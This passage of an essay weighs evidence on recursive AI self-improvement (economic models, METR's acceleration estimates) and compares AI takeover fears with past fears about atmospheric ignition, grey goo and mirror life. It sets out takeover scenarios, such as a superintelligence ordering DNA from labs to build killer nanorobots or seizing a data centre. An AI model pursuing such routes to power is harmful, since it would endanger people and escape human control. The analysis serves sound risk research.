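But his figure weakens Bostrom's model less than he suggests. It measures the effort behind each doubling, whereas Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort behind each additional unit. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts grew about 3 million-fold at Moore's pace. If each doubling took eighteen times as much effort by the end, each additional transistor still took far less than at the start, and recalcitrance fell roughly as 1/*I*^0.8. With that exponent in the calculation above, intelligence would take 23 months instead of 18 to grow a thousandfold, so even if the chip industry is a good guide, harder ideas alone would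 not delay Bostrom's explosion by much. Thorstad's case therefore depends on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, and on bottlenecks.

Several of his empirical premises have become dated since 2024. He wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of performance that keeps growing exponentially. The evaluation group METR now has one, the "time horizon", which is how long a task takes humans if a model can complete it half the time. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's estimates that the time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 and every 131 days since 2023. The later rate is about sevenfold a year. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year, so by this measure performance has recently grown faster than computing power.

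Thorstad also suspected that algorithms might already be close to the best achievable. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell 700-fold in seven years. Thorstad also expected the end of Moore's law to slow AI down, but companies have so far compensated by buying more chips.

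His historical figures, the rule about nine-tenths of a process and his objection to Chalmers are not out of date. The objection also applies to the time horizon, because seven years of doubling do not show that it will keep doubling.

### How easily can researchers replace chips?

Economists have restated much of this argument in terms of measurable elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. Suppose AI algorithms become 1% more efficient while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. If this raises the rate of further discovery by more than 1%, progress accelerates by itself. If it raises the rate by less, progress slows unless companies keep adding chips or people. In older industries such as farming and semiconductors, this elasticity is below 1.

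AI may differ because better AI also supplies more researchers. How much they would achieve depends on whether they can do without extra computing power for experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. When σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output, and at zero the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

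For example, suppose chips and researchers matter equally, and a laboratory gets a hundred times as many researchers without any more chips. If σ is 2, its effective research effort grows about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, the effort almost doubles, and adding even more researchers could never more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this implies for a software-only explosion, meaning one without extra chips. They described the growth of algorithm quality, *A*, as

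dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ,

where *F* is the research effort from labour and computing power together, and θ sets the general pace. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and φ shows how past discoveries affect new ones. If AI can fully replace human researchers and σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which earlier studies suggest is possible. If σ is below 1, it requires φ > 1. In that case human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

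They then estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treated computing power as a single input, they got 2.58, which means researchers can easily substitute for computing power. Because experiments on larger models need more computing power, they also counted how many experiments the laboratories could run near the size of their biggest models. This gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean researchers cannot substitute for experiments at all.

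Both answers come from the same 27 observations. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on computing. The price of a unit of computing fell, so they seem to have used computing in place of staff because it got cheaper. But the price of a *frontier* experiment rose faster than wages, so it also appears that they had to keep buying experiments whatever the cost.

The data are too weak to decide between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, because a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues put 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 into experiments and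 10% into final training runs.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by looking at the whole loop. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI alone is enough to speed up AI progress, with no growth in chips or human researchers. It occurs if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort
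- the effect of more capable AI on research effort
- the effect of better algorithms on AI's capability

They set the return to research at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and estimate the effect of better algorithms at 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if the remaining number exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

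They estimated the actual figure by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. In February 2025, the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. In a later survey, Anthropic staff said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required productivity to grow more than ninefold.

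The fourfold figure is probably too high. METR (2026) judged a similar survey in an earlier Anthropic report to be weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Staff who work faster also cannot speed up research proportionally if they have to wait for experiments. Both problems suggest a true figure below 9%.

Other problems with the calculation could mean that it understates how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising. If the first eight points had contributed nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. One estimate they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, and that change alone would lower the threshold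 to about 7%, below the 9% average. They call their calculation back-of-the-envelope and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even if progress crosses the threshold, it may only produce what they call a growth spurt. AI might get very good at optimising some parts of model training, until the parts it cannot improve account for nearly all the cost. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

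### Capability and efficiency

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to models in which enough poor researchers can replace a good one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates AI's capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, which is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

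In his model both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster while people hold up the rest. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. He expresses each as a return, the number of times it doubles when research effort doubles, and both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion. (For capability, he counts doublings of the most research that could be done if computing power were unlimited.)

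He estimated capability from METR's time horizons. If the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs a human. This gives a return of 3.45. For efficiency he got only 1.07, by dividing its annual growth rate (0.92) by that of research staff (0.86).

Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its plausible range, 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He says this figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Published growth rates for efficiency run from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The lowest gives a return of 0.1 and no explosion, while the highest gives a return of 1.4. His model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't settle the question Whitfill and Wu left open.

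### Chips, power, data and experiments

Chips are scarce, but the supply is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. They warn that shortages of electricity or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, may hold it back later.

Training runs have been growing faster than the world's total AI computing power, which limits how long present trends can last. If the largest run now uses 1% of that total, and training runs grow 4.5-fold a year while the total grows 3.3-fold, a single run would need all of it after about 15 years. Growth in training runs would have to slow before then unless chip factories and power companies increased supply faster.

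Politics may slow AI's self-improvement before a shortage of electricity does. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But more capable AI earns more money, which companies can spend on chips and power stations. Money and time can relieve a shortage of electricity, so critics should not treat it as a fixed physical limit.

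A software-only explosion is supposed to need no additional chips, but it may depend on them indirectly. Tadepalli cites a study of improvements in algorithms that together made training 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the training run account for a factor of 2,700, and the rest account for a factor of 2.6. If laboratories had stopped building larger models, they might have missed most of the gain. But perhaps they found methods that suit large models because they were building large models, and would have looked for other methods if they had had fewer chips. We cannot tell from the historical record which is true.

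Data may also run short. Some researchers think most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text, a gain that can be made only once. Others find that newer algorithms learn more from the same data. AI can also help create new training tasks, especially in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is less clear how AI would create good data on tasks that take months to judge, such as choosing a research programme. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration confined to easily checked work is more likely in the near term than a general one.

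Human time is another bottleneck. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that does not make their research eight times faster. As Thomas Kwa argues, if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can speed up research only up to a limit.

### What METR measured

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outsiders with access to internal data tried to measure AI's self-improvement loop directly. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmarks, staffing and computing over eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

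Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. Outsiders cannot check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

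Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. In one model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both doubles it. After allowing for the extra computing, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If he is right, AI is still speeding up research, but the acceleration depends on chips and would weaken if their supply stopped growing.

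OpenAI published a second set of measurements, the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before later training teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

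That may have been a one-time catch-up rather than an explosion. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. When it fixed the problem, two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power took effect almost at once.

Loss also differs from capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. It attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and get feedback. In 2026, loss may instead have changed without a matching change in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes do not show the sudden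 break seen in the loss data. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

AI progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration around the time that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared. A fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that companies had not trained their models for such conditions.

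### Does faster progress mean an explosion?

These measurements are good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, at least on tasks with clear answers. Critics who called recursive self-improvement purely imaginary were wrong. But faster progress can come from a process that later slows down. In every row of the table of Bostrom's model, the system starts by contributing as much design effort as everyone else combined, so progress is at first twice as fast as it would be without the system, whether the thousandfold gain then takes 18 months or 2,150 years. METR's estimate is close to this starting point, so we cannot use it to tell which row describes our situation.

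Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that bottlenecks could still appear. The extrapolation assumes that the acceleration will continue, and a single comparison between two periods is little evidence that it will. Better evidence would be a laboratory whose progress kept accelerating while its chips and staff stayed constant, or at least a series of measurements in which each new model raised research productivity by more than the last. Outsiders have neither, since companies keep adding chips and publish little about how they use them.

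AI self-improvement could still be dangerous even if shortages put a firm limit on it. If AI sped up nine-tenths of research without limit and left the rest unchanged, laboratories would make ten years of progress in one. Algorithms have recently tripled in efficiency each year, so ten years of progress at that rate would be a 59,000-fold gain, provided enough ideas remained to be found. Governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the usual time to respond to each new system.

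## How have earlier scenarios about technologies that did not exist fared?

Nobody can yet compare the forecasts about self-improving AI with the outcome. A few earlier cases offer a partial test, because scientists analysed a dangerous technology before anyone had built it, and we can see how well their analysis has held up. During the Second World War, physicists worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. In 1986, Eric Drexler described self-copying nanorobots that could consume every living thing. In 2024, a group of scientists warned against making bacteria out of mirror-image molecules.

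### A bomb that might ignite the atmosphere

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might make the air so hot that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the neighbouring air until its nitrogen fused too, and so on around the world. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Robert Oppenheimer went to Chicago that summer to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, and they concluded that they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when the first bomb was tested in July 1945.

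A year later, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report. They reasoned that a nuclear fire can spread only if each new region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Production depends on how often nitrogen nuclei collide, how often those collisions cause fusion, and how much energy each fusion releases. The air loses energy mainly through electrons, which break away from their nuclei at such high temperatures. They pick up energy from the fast-moving nuclei and give it off as X-rays when they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.

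The three physicists had no measurements, so they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they expected from any common reaction. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, was in the thousands at lower temperatures but fell to about 1.6 at the highest.

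The safety margin of 1.6 applies at around 100 billion degrees, and Wiescher and Langanke write that bombs heat the air to only a few million. A large volume of air would also have to be this hot, because the helium nuclei that carry away most of the fusion energy travel about 57 metres through air and would escape from a smaller fireball before they could heat it. Heating just the nitrogen nuclei in a sphere of that radius to 100 billion degrees would take about 7 × 10^19 joules, the energy of nearly 18,000 megatons of TNT. The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet one in 1961, released 50 megatons. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air in this way. On that assumption, the 1945 bomb was too weak by a factor of about 90 million.

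In such a large fireball, the X-rays would also collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints part of the abstract, in which the three physicists concluded that losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions".

They could not entirely exclude a more complicated, self-sustaining kind of burning. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world with radioactivity. They called for more work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The Castle Bravo test in 1954 showed that their caution was reasonable, because its designers had overlooked a reaction.

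As bombs grew more powerful, the estimated safety margin shrank. Underwater tests raised new questions because water is denser than air and contains more hydrogen. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe about the danger of igniting the sea. Bridgman admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics, and he mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had relied on a flimsy argument.

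The missing measurements came in the 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to study these reactions. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the results mattered. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's group had assumed, so the real margin was wider. In 1979, two physicists at Livermore, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that igniting an ocean would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the Earth's oceans contain.

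The calculations and measurements are better evidence than the fact that the 1945 test did not burn the atmosphere, because nobody would have survived to record the opposite result. The same is true of particle colliders. The Oak Ridge experiment could have shown that nitrogen fuses more easily than the theorists had assumed, and someone would have been alive to read the result.

### Grey goo and the argument about fingers

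Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which programmable assemblers would build objects, including copies of themselves, atom by atom. He warned that tough, omnivorous artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He wrote that a simple laboratory accident could start this scenario, which became known as grey goo.

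The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such assemblers were impossible. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to guide all the atoms around the reaction site at once. It would need many manipulator arms, or "fingers", which would be too fat to fit because they would themselves be made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off.

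Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, already build complicated molecules very precisely by bringing the right parts together. His machines would do the same mechanically, by pressing reactive molecules against a chosen spot. In an exchange published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they work in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they did not use enzymes and water. Drexler cited his earlier technical work on machines that would operate without water.

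Smalley argued well against a universal assembler that could put any atom anywhere, but he did not show that every kind of mechanical assembly is impossible. The ribosome proves that a molecular machine can follow instructions to build other molecules, but not that anyone can build a diamond version. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing might become. That was a fair verdict, since neither Smalley nor Drexler had an experiment that could settle the debate.

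### How fast could nanorobots eat the biosphere?

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, set aside the question of whether anyone could build the machines. He assumed that they worked and calculated how quickly they could convert all life on Earth into copies of themselves. If nothing else slows them down, the time required is

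t = τ ln(M/m),

where τ is roughly the time a robot needs to copy itself, m is the mass of the first robot and M is the final mass of them all. Freitas estimated that the simplest robot would need 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10^−18 kilograms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. The robots would consist largely of carbon, and the living world contains enough of it for about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of them. With these figures, they would finish in a little over two hours.

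He then considered what would slow the robots down. Existing nanomachine designs require up to 8% sulphur, while the human body, his stand-in for living matter, contains only 0.2%. For robots built to those designs, gathering enough sulphur could make copying take 41 times as long, or about three and a half days instead of two hours. This is a bottleneck rather than a hard limit, because a better design might need less sulphur.

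The robots would also need time to spread. If they drifted on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would take about a month to cover the Earth from a single laboratory, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced release sites. Distance would therefore give people some protection against an accident but very little against a well-organised attacker.

The strongest limit in Freitas's analysis is waste heat. He assumed that building a kilogram of robots would release about 100 megajoules, several times the energy in a kilogram of wood. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster only if it gets hotter. If the surface is at absolute temperature T, the last doubling of the robot population takes at least

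t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S),

where E is the heat released during that doubling, R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and S is the incoming power of sunlight.

His value for E looks too high. He multiplied 100 megajoules per kilogram by the 5 × 10^15 kilograms of all living things, but there is only enough carbon to build a quarter of that mass in robots, and the last doubling would build only half of them. His value is about five times the energy released by burning the entire biosphere. The table compares his times with corrected ones. The last column shows his times for robots that release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which Drexler thought possible in theory but no known design could achieve.

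| Average surface temperature | Freitas, 100 MJ/kg | Corrected, 100 MJ/kg | Freitas, 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4 degrees of warming) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 2 weeks | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 2 days | 17 minutes |

Even with the correction, waste heat would lengthen the catastrophe from a few hours to days or months. Robots that worked slowly to avoid overheating would still warm the planet by several degrees, so Freitas concluded that people would have time to detect and stop them. He also thought such complicated machines were very unlikely to arise by accident.

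In a mailing-list post a few weeks later, *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, McCluskey (2000) pointed out that the robots would not need to convert everything to kill it. They might turn 10% of the local plants and animals into new robots, cut up the rest and leave it for later. McCluskey estimated that they could then spread about ten times as fast as the heat limit suggests. The relevant quantity is the least energy needed to kill, which Freitas had not used in his main calculation. McCluskey also doubted that early detection would be enough, since people have often noticed epidemics, wildfires and invasions early and still failed to stop them.

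One of Freitas's own variants supports McCluskey's second point. In the "grey dust" scenario, airborne robots live on sunlight and carbon dioxide and multiply until they block out the Sun. Freitas calculated that they would dim sunlight by 1%, which existing instruments could detect, after 1.85 days and block it completely after 2.0 days, leaving about three and a half hours to respond. More sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning, and Freitas proposed clearing the air with a fleet of defensive nanorobots carrying fine nets, launched from a million sites. But this defence works only if the fleet already exists, and in Bostrom's assembler story the dangerous replicators arrive before the defences.

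Freitas put a useful bound on one version of the scenario, in which robots convert the whole biosphere and release about 100 megajoules of waste heat per kilogram. He did not show that people would survive a less thorough attack.

Drexler later changed his view of the danger. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not require free-roaming machines that copy themselves. A factory could hold its tiny tools in fixed positions, feed them special chemicals and control them from outside, and it would be no more likely to get out of control than an ordinary industrial robot. Building a runaway replicator on purpose would still be possible, but it would be difficult and have little commercial use. Phoenix and Drexler were more worried about new weapons and an arms race. Their revision removes most of the original accident scenario but does little against deliberate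 misuse, which Bostrom had already ranked as the greater danger in 2002.

### "Diamondoid bacteria" in stories of AI takeover

Nanorobots have since reappeared in arguments about AI. In an example Eliezer Yudkowsky has used for years, a superintelligence works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories. It then mixes the proteins they send back to make a primitive molecular factory. That factory builds a better one, and eventually the superintelligence has nanorobots that can kill everyone. Yudkowsky has called them "diamondoid bacteria".

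In 2023, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, investigated how much research lay behind the phrase. Yudkowsky appears to have invented it in a 2021 tweet. But a research programme had tried to build objects from diamond-like carbon by pushing molecules into place. Freitas and his colleague Ralph Merkle started it in the early 2000s, hoping to finish the basic steps by 2023 and sell working nanofactories by 2030.

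Their first task was to put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale a tool holds atoms by bonding with them chemically, so it has to press them against the surface until they bond there too, and then break the first bond without breaking the second. In one set of simulations, a tool with a germanium tip pulled the carbon away again four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. These results gave some support to Smalley's complaint about sticky fingers. In a later simulation by the group, the germanium tip succeeded every time, though titotal found this hard to believe.

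Only one experimental team joined the programme. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had been a prominent sceptic but thought the idea deserved a test. The team gave up on diamond after ten months because imaging individual atoms on its surface is extremely difficult, and without an image the researchers could not tell whether they had moved anything. They turned to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond.

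Other kinds of nanotechnology have done better. IBM researchers spelled their company's name with xenon atoms in 1990, and another team moved selected silicon atoms by mechanical force in 2003. Chemists have built a molecular arm that picks up a molecule and puts it down elsewhere, and biologists can fold DNA into boxes and other shapes. None of these creations can gather its own materials and copy itself. A commenter on titotal's essay knew of two or three companies still pursuing mechanical assembly, so work in the field has not stopped entirely.

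titotal guessed that, at the 2023 pace of research, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would take at least 60 years, if it ever arrived. Faster AI research makes that estimate less reliable, but it does less to remove the practical obstacles, because a person or machine still has to prepare the samples, run the microscope and find out what went wrong.

Some readers replied that titotal had studied what human researchers could do, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about a superintelligence. This is a fair objection to the 60-year figure. But another reader asked what could count as evidence against such a scenario, if not the physical difficulties of carrying it out. If people can answer every difficulty by making the imagined machine more intelligent, no evidence about chemistry can count against the scenario.

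Others said that the nanorobots were only an example and that an AI could use engineered bacteria or some other weapon. One commenter compared this to a passenger who keeps warning that a ship's boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, the passenger says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The ship may still sink, but we should trust the passenger's prediction somewhat less. How much less depends on how many independent routes remain. If an AI had five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 41%. Removing the nanorobots leaves four routes and lowers the chance to 34%. A larger reduction would be reasonable if people had chosen the nanorobots as their most convincing example, because a weak best example would suggest that they had not examined the other routes carefully either.

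Nordmann had complained that ethicists debated nanotechnology without checking whether anyone could build it, and titotal later checked. The result weakens any AI takeover scenario that requires diamond nanorobots within a few years, but it has little bearing on other ways an AI might cause harm.

### Why biologists warned against mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are useful in medical research partly because the body breaks them down slowly.

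In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause a global disaster. The immune system, and the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria, recognise many of their targets by the shapes of their molecules. If these defences failed to recognise a mirror bacterium, it might infect people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop it. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safety measures, unless strong new evidence showed that they would be safe. They thought the technology was at least ten years away and would need large investments.

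Several members of the group had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one and gave up the project. Researchers had often assumed that a mirror organism would be harmless because it could hardly interact with ordinary life. Discussions with immunologists and ecologists persuaded them that this lack of interaction could make it dangerous, because the things that normally kill bacteria might not affect it. Scientists who give up their own research are more convincing than people who warn about a rival's, although this does not prove them right.

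Mirror bacteria are also less speculative than grey goo. The chemical laws that make an ordinary bacterium work apply almost exactly to its mirror image, so we have good reason to think that a mirror bacterium could live if it had mirror-image food. We don't know whether people can build one, or whether it could survive where most food has the wrong handedness. When the warning appeared, nobody had built even an ordinary living cell from scratch.

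Critics have concentrated on the second question. Some doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough to eat outside a laboratory or compete with bacteria that have had billions of years to adapt. The group replies that some nutrients have no handedness. Others think the immune system might recognise more of a mirror organism than the group fears. Researchers can study some of this safely by testing individual mirror molecules, but they cannot fully test how a whole mirror organism would behave without creating the danger they want to avoid. Critics also object that the threat is remote, while broad restrictions could immediately obstruct useful work on mirror-image drugs. The group did not ask for a ban on such work, so the practical dispute is about how close to a complete organism researchers should be allowed to get.

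The warning drew a quick response. According to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, researchers met at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the risks, and that year UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. The recommendation is not binding on laboratories. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that many scientists expect mirror bacteria to become possible eventually, and that some of them are pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

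By the summer of 2026, the case against building mirror organisms had wide support. Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" on this, but Ireland adds that prevention is proving harder than one might think. In November, Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life, which remains hypothetical.

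This agreement is about whether to take the risk, and people can reach it without agreeing on how likely harm is. A biologist who thinks a mirror bacterium would probably starve can still oppose making one, because most of the expected benefits come from mirror molecules and do not require a living organism.

### Why the three scenarios fared differently

All three technologies were imaginary when people first raised the alarm, so nobody could have used that fact to decide which fear to dismiss. It helped when a scenario included a mechanism specific enough to check. Teller's scenario required one quantity to exceed another, and it did not, even when he and his colleagues chose every uncertain number to favour disaster. Experimenters then measured the most important unknown, and the result made the fire even less likely.

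Grey goo never had such a clear test. Its supporters could avoid some of the limits by changing the robots' design, energy use or method of killing. Freitas's calculation and the failed work on diamond made the fast, accidental version much less believable, but they did not rule out slower or deliberate versions. Critics can fairly say that Drexler paid too little attention to heat, materials and practical chemistry in 1986, but Freitas, who did the calculation, was also a nanotechnology enthusiast.

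The mirror-life warning has lasted so far because it concerns existing organisms with one feature changed, and because nobody has found a decisive reason to think the result would be harmless. It has had only two years of scrutiny, compared with four decades for grey goo. New evidence about whether mirror organisms could find food or evade immune systems could still refute it.

We cannot infer from these cases how often such fears turn out to be right. They are famous, well-documented examples rather than a random sample, and no list of past fears could include one that had ended humanity. Only the fear of atmospheric ignition has been settled. Applying Laplace's rule of succession to that single case gives a one in three chance that the next such fear is justified, but the estimate is that high only because it rests on so little data.

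## Would a superior intelligence gain power over the physical world?

Stories of AI takeover often include nanorobots because a computer program cannot move matter by itself and needs some way to act on the world. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, argues that predictions of doom usually don't explain how a machine would get from great intelligence to unlimited power.

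### What a machine would need

Mueller argues that a machine would need more than intelligence to gain power over the physical world. It would also need energy, a steady supply of parts and materials, and effectors, which are means of acting on matter, such as robot arms or vehicles. And it would have to get past rivals, whether people or other machines, who want the same resources or want to stop it. According to Georgia Tech's summary of his paper, Mueller thinks a data centre could not meet these needs by itself and would require human help to become all-powerful.

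A program that seized a data centre would still depend on people outside it. The centre's chips eventually fail, and replacing them takes a chip factory. The factory needs pure chemicals and specialised machines from many countries, and all of its suppliers need electricity and skilled workers.

Mueller applies the argument to Bostrom's well-known story of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It ends up turning the Earth, and then much of space, into paperclips and paperclip factories. Mueller objects that a paperclip maker has to get steel from people who want it for other purposes. The world makes nearly 2 billion tonnes of steel a year, so at roughly $600 a tonne the machine would need more than $1 trillion to buy one year's output. In practice it would need even more, because its purchases would raise the price of steel, and the glut of paperclips would make each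 one nearly worthless.

A clever enough machine might earn its money in a more profitable business, or take the steel without paying, so economics does not rule the outcome out. But it would have to win a long series of conflicts with owners, competitors and governments, and the story leaves those conflicts out.

Mueller also complains that Bostrom adds advanced nanotechnology without explaining it. A superintelligence with a machine that could build anything from nearby atoms would no longer need steelworks, suppliers or workers. But nobody has built such a machine, and even a superintelligence would need laboratories to develop one, and those would at first belong to people.

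Mueller's appeal to physics is weaker. According to Georgia Tech's summary, he argues that basic physical laws would prevent a super AI, but the known limits on computation are far above the human brain's capacity.

### Acting through people, money and machines

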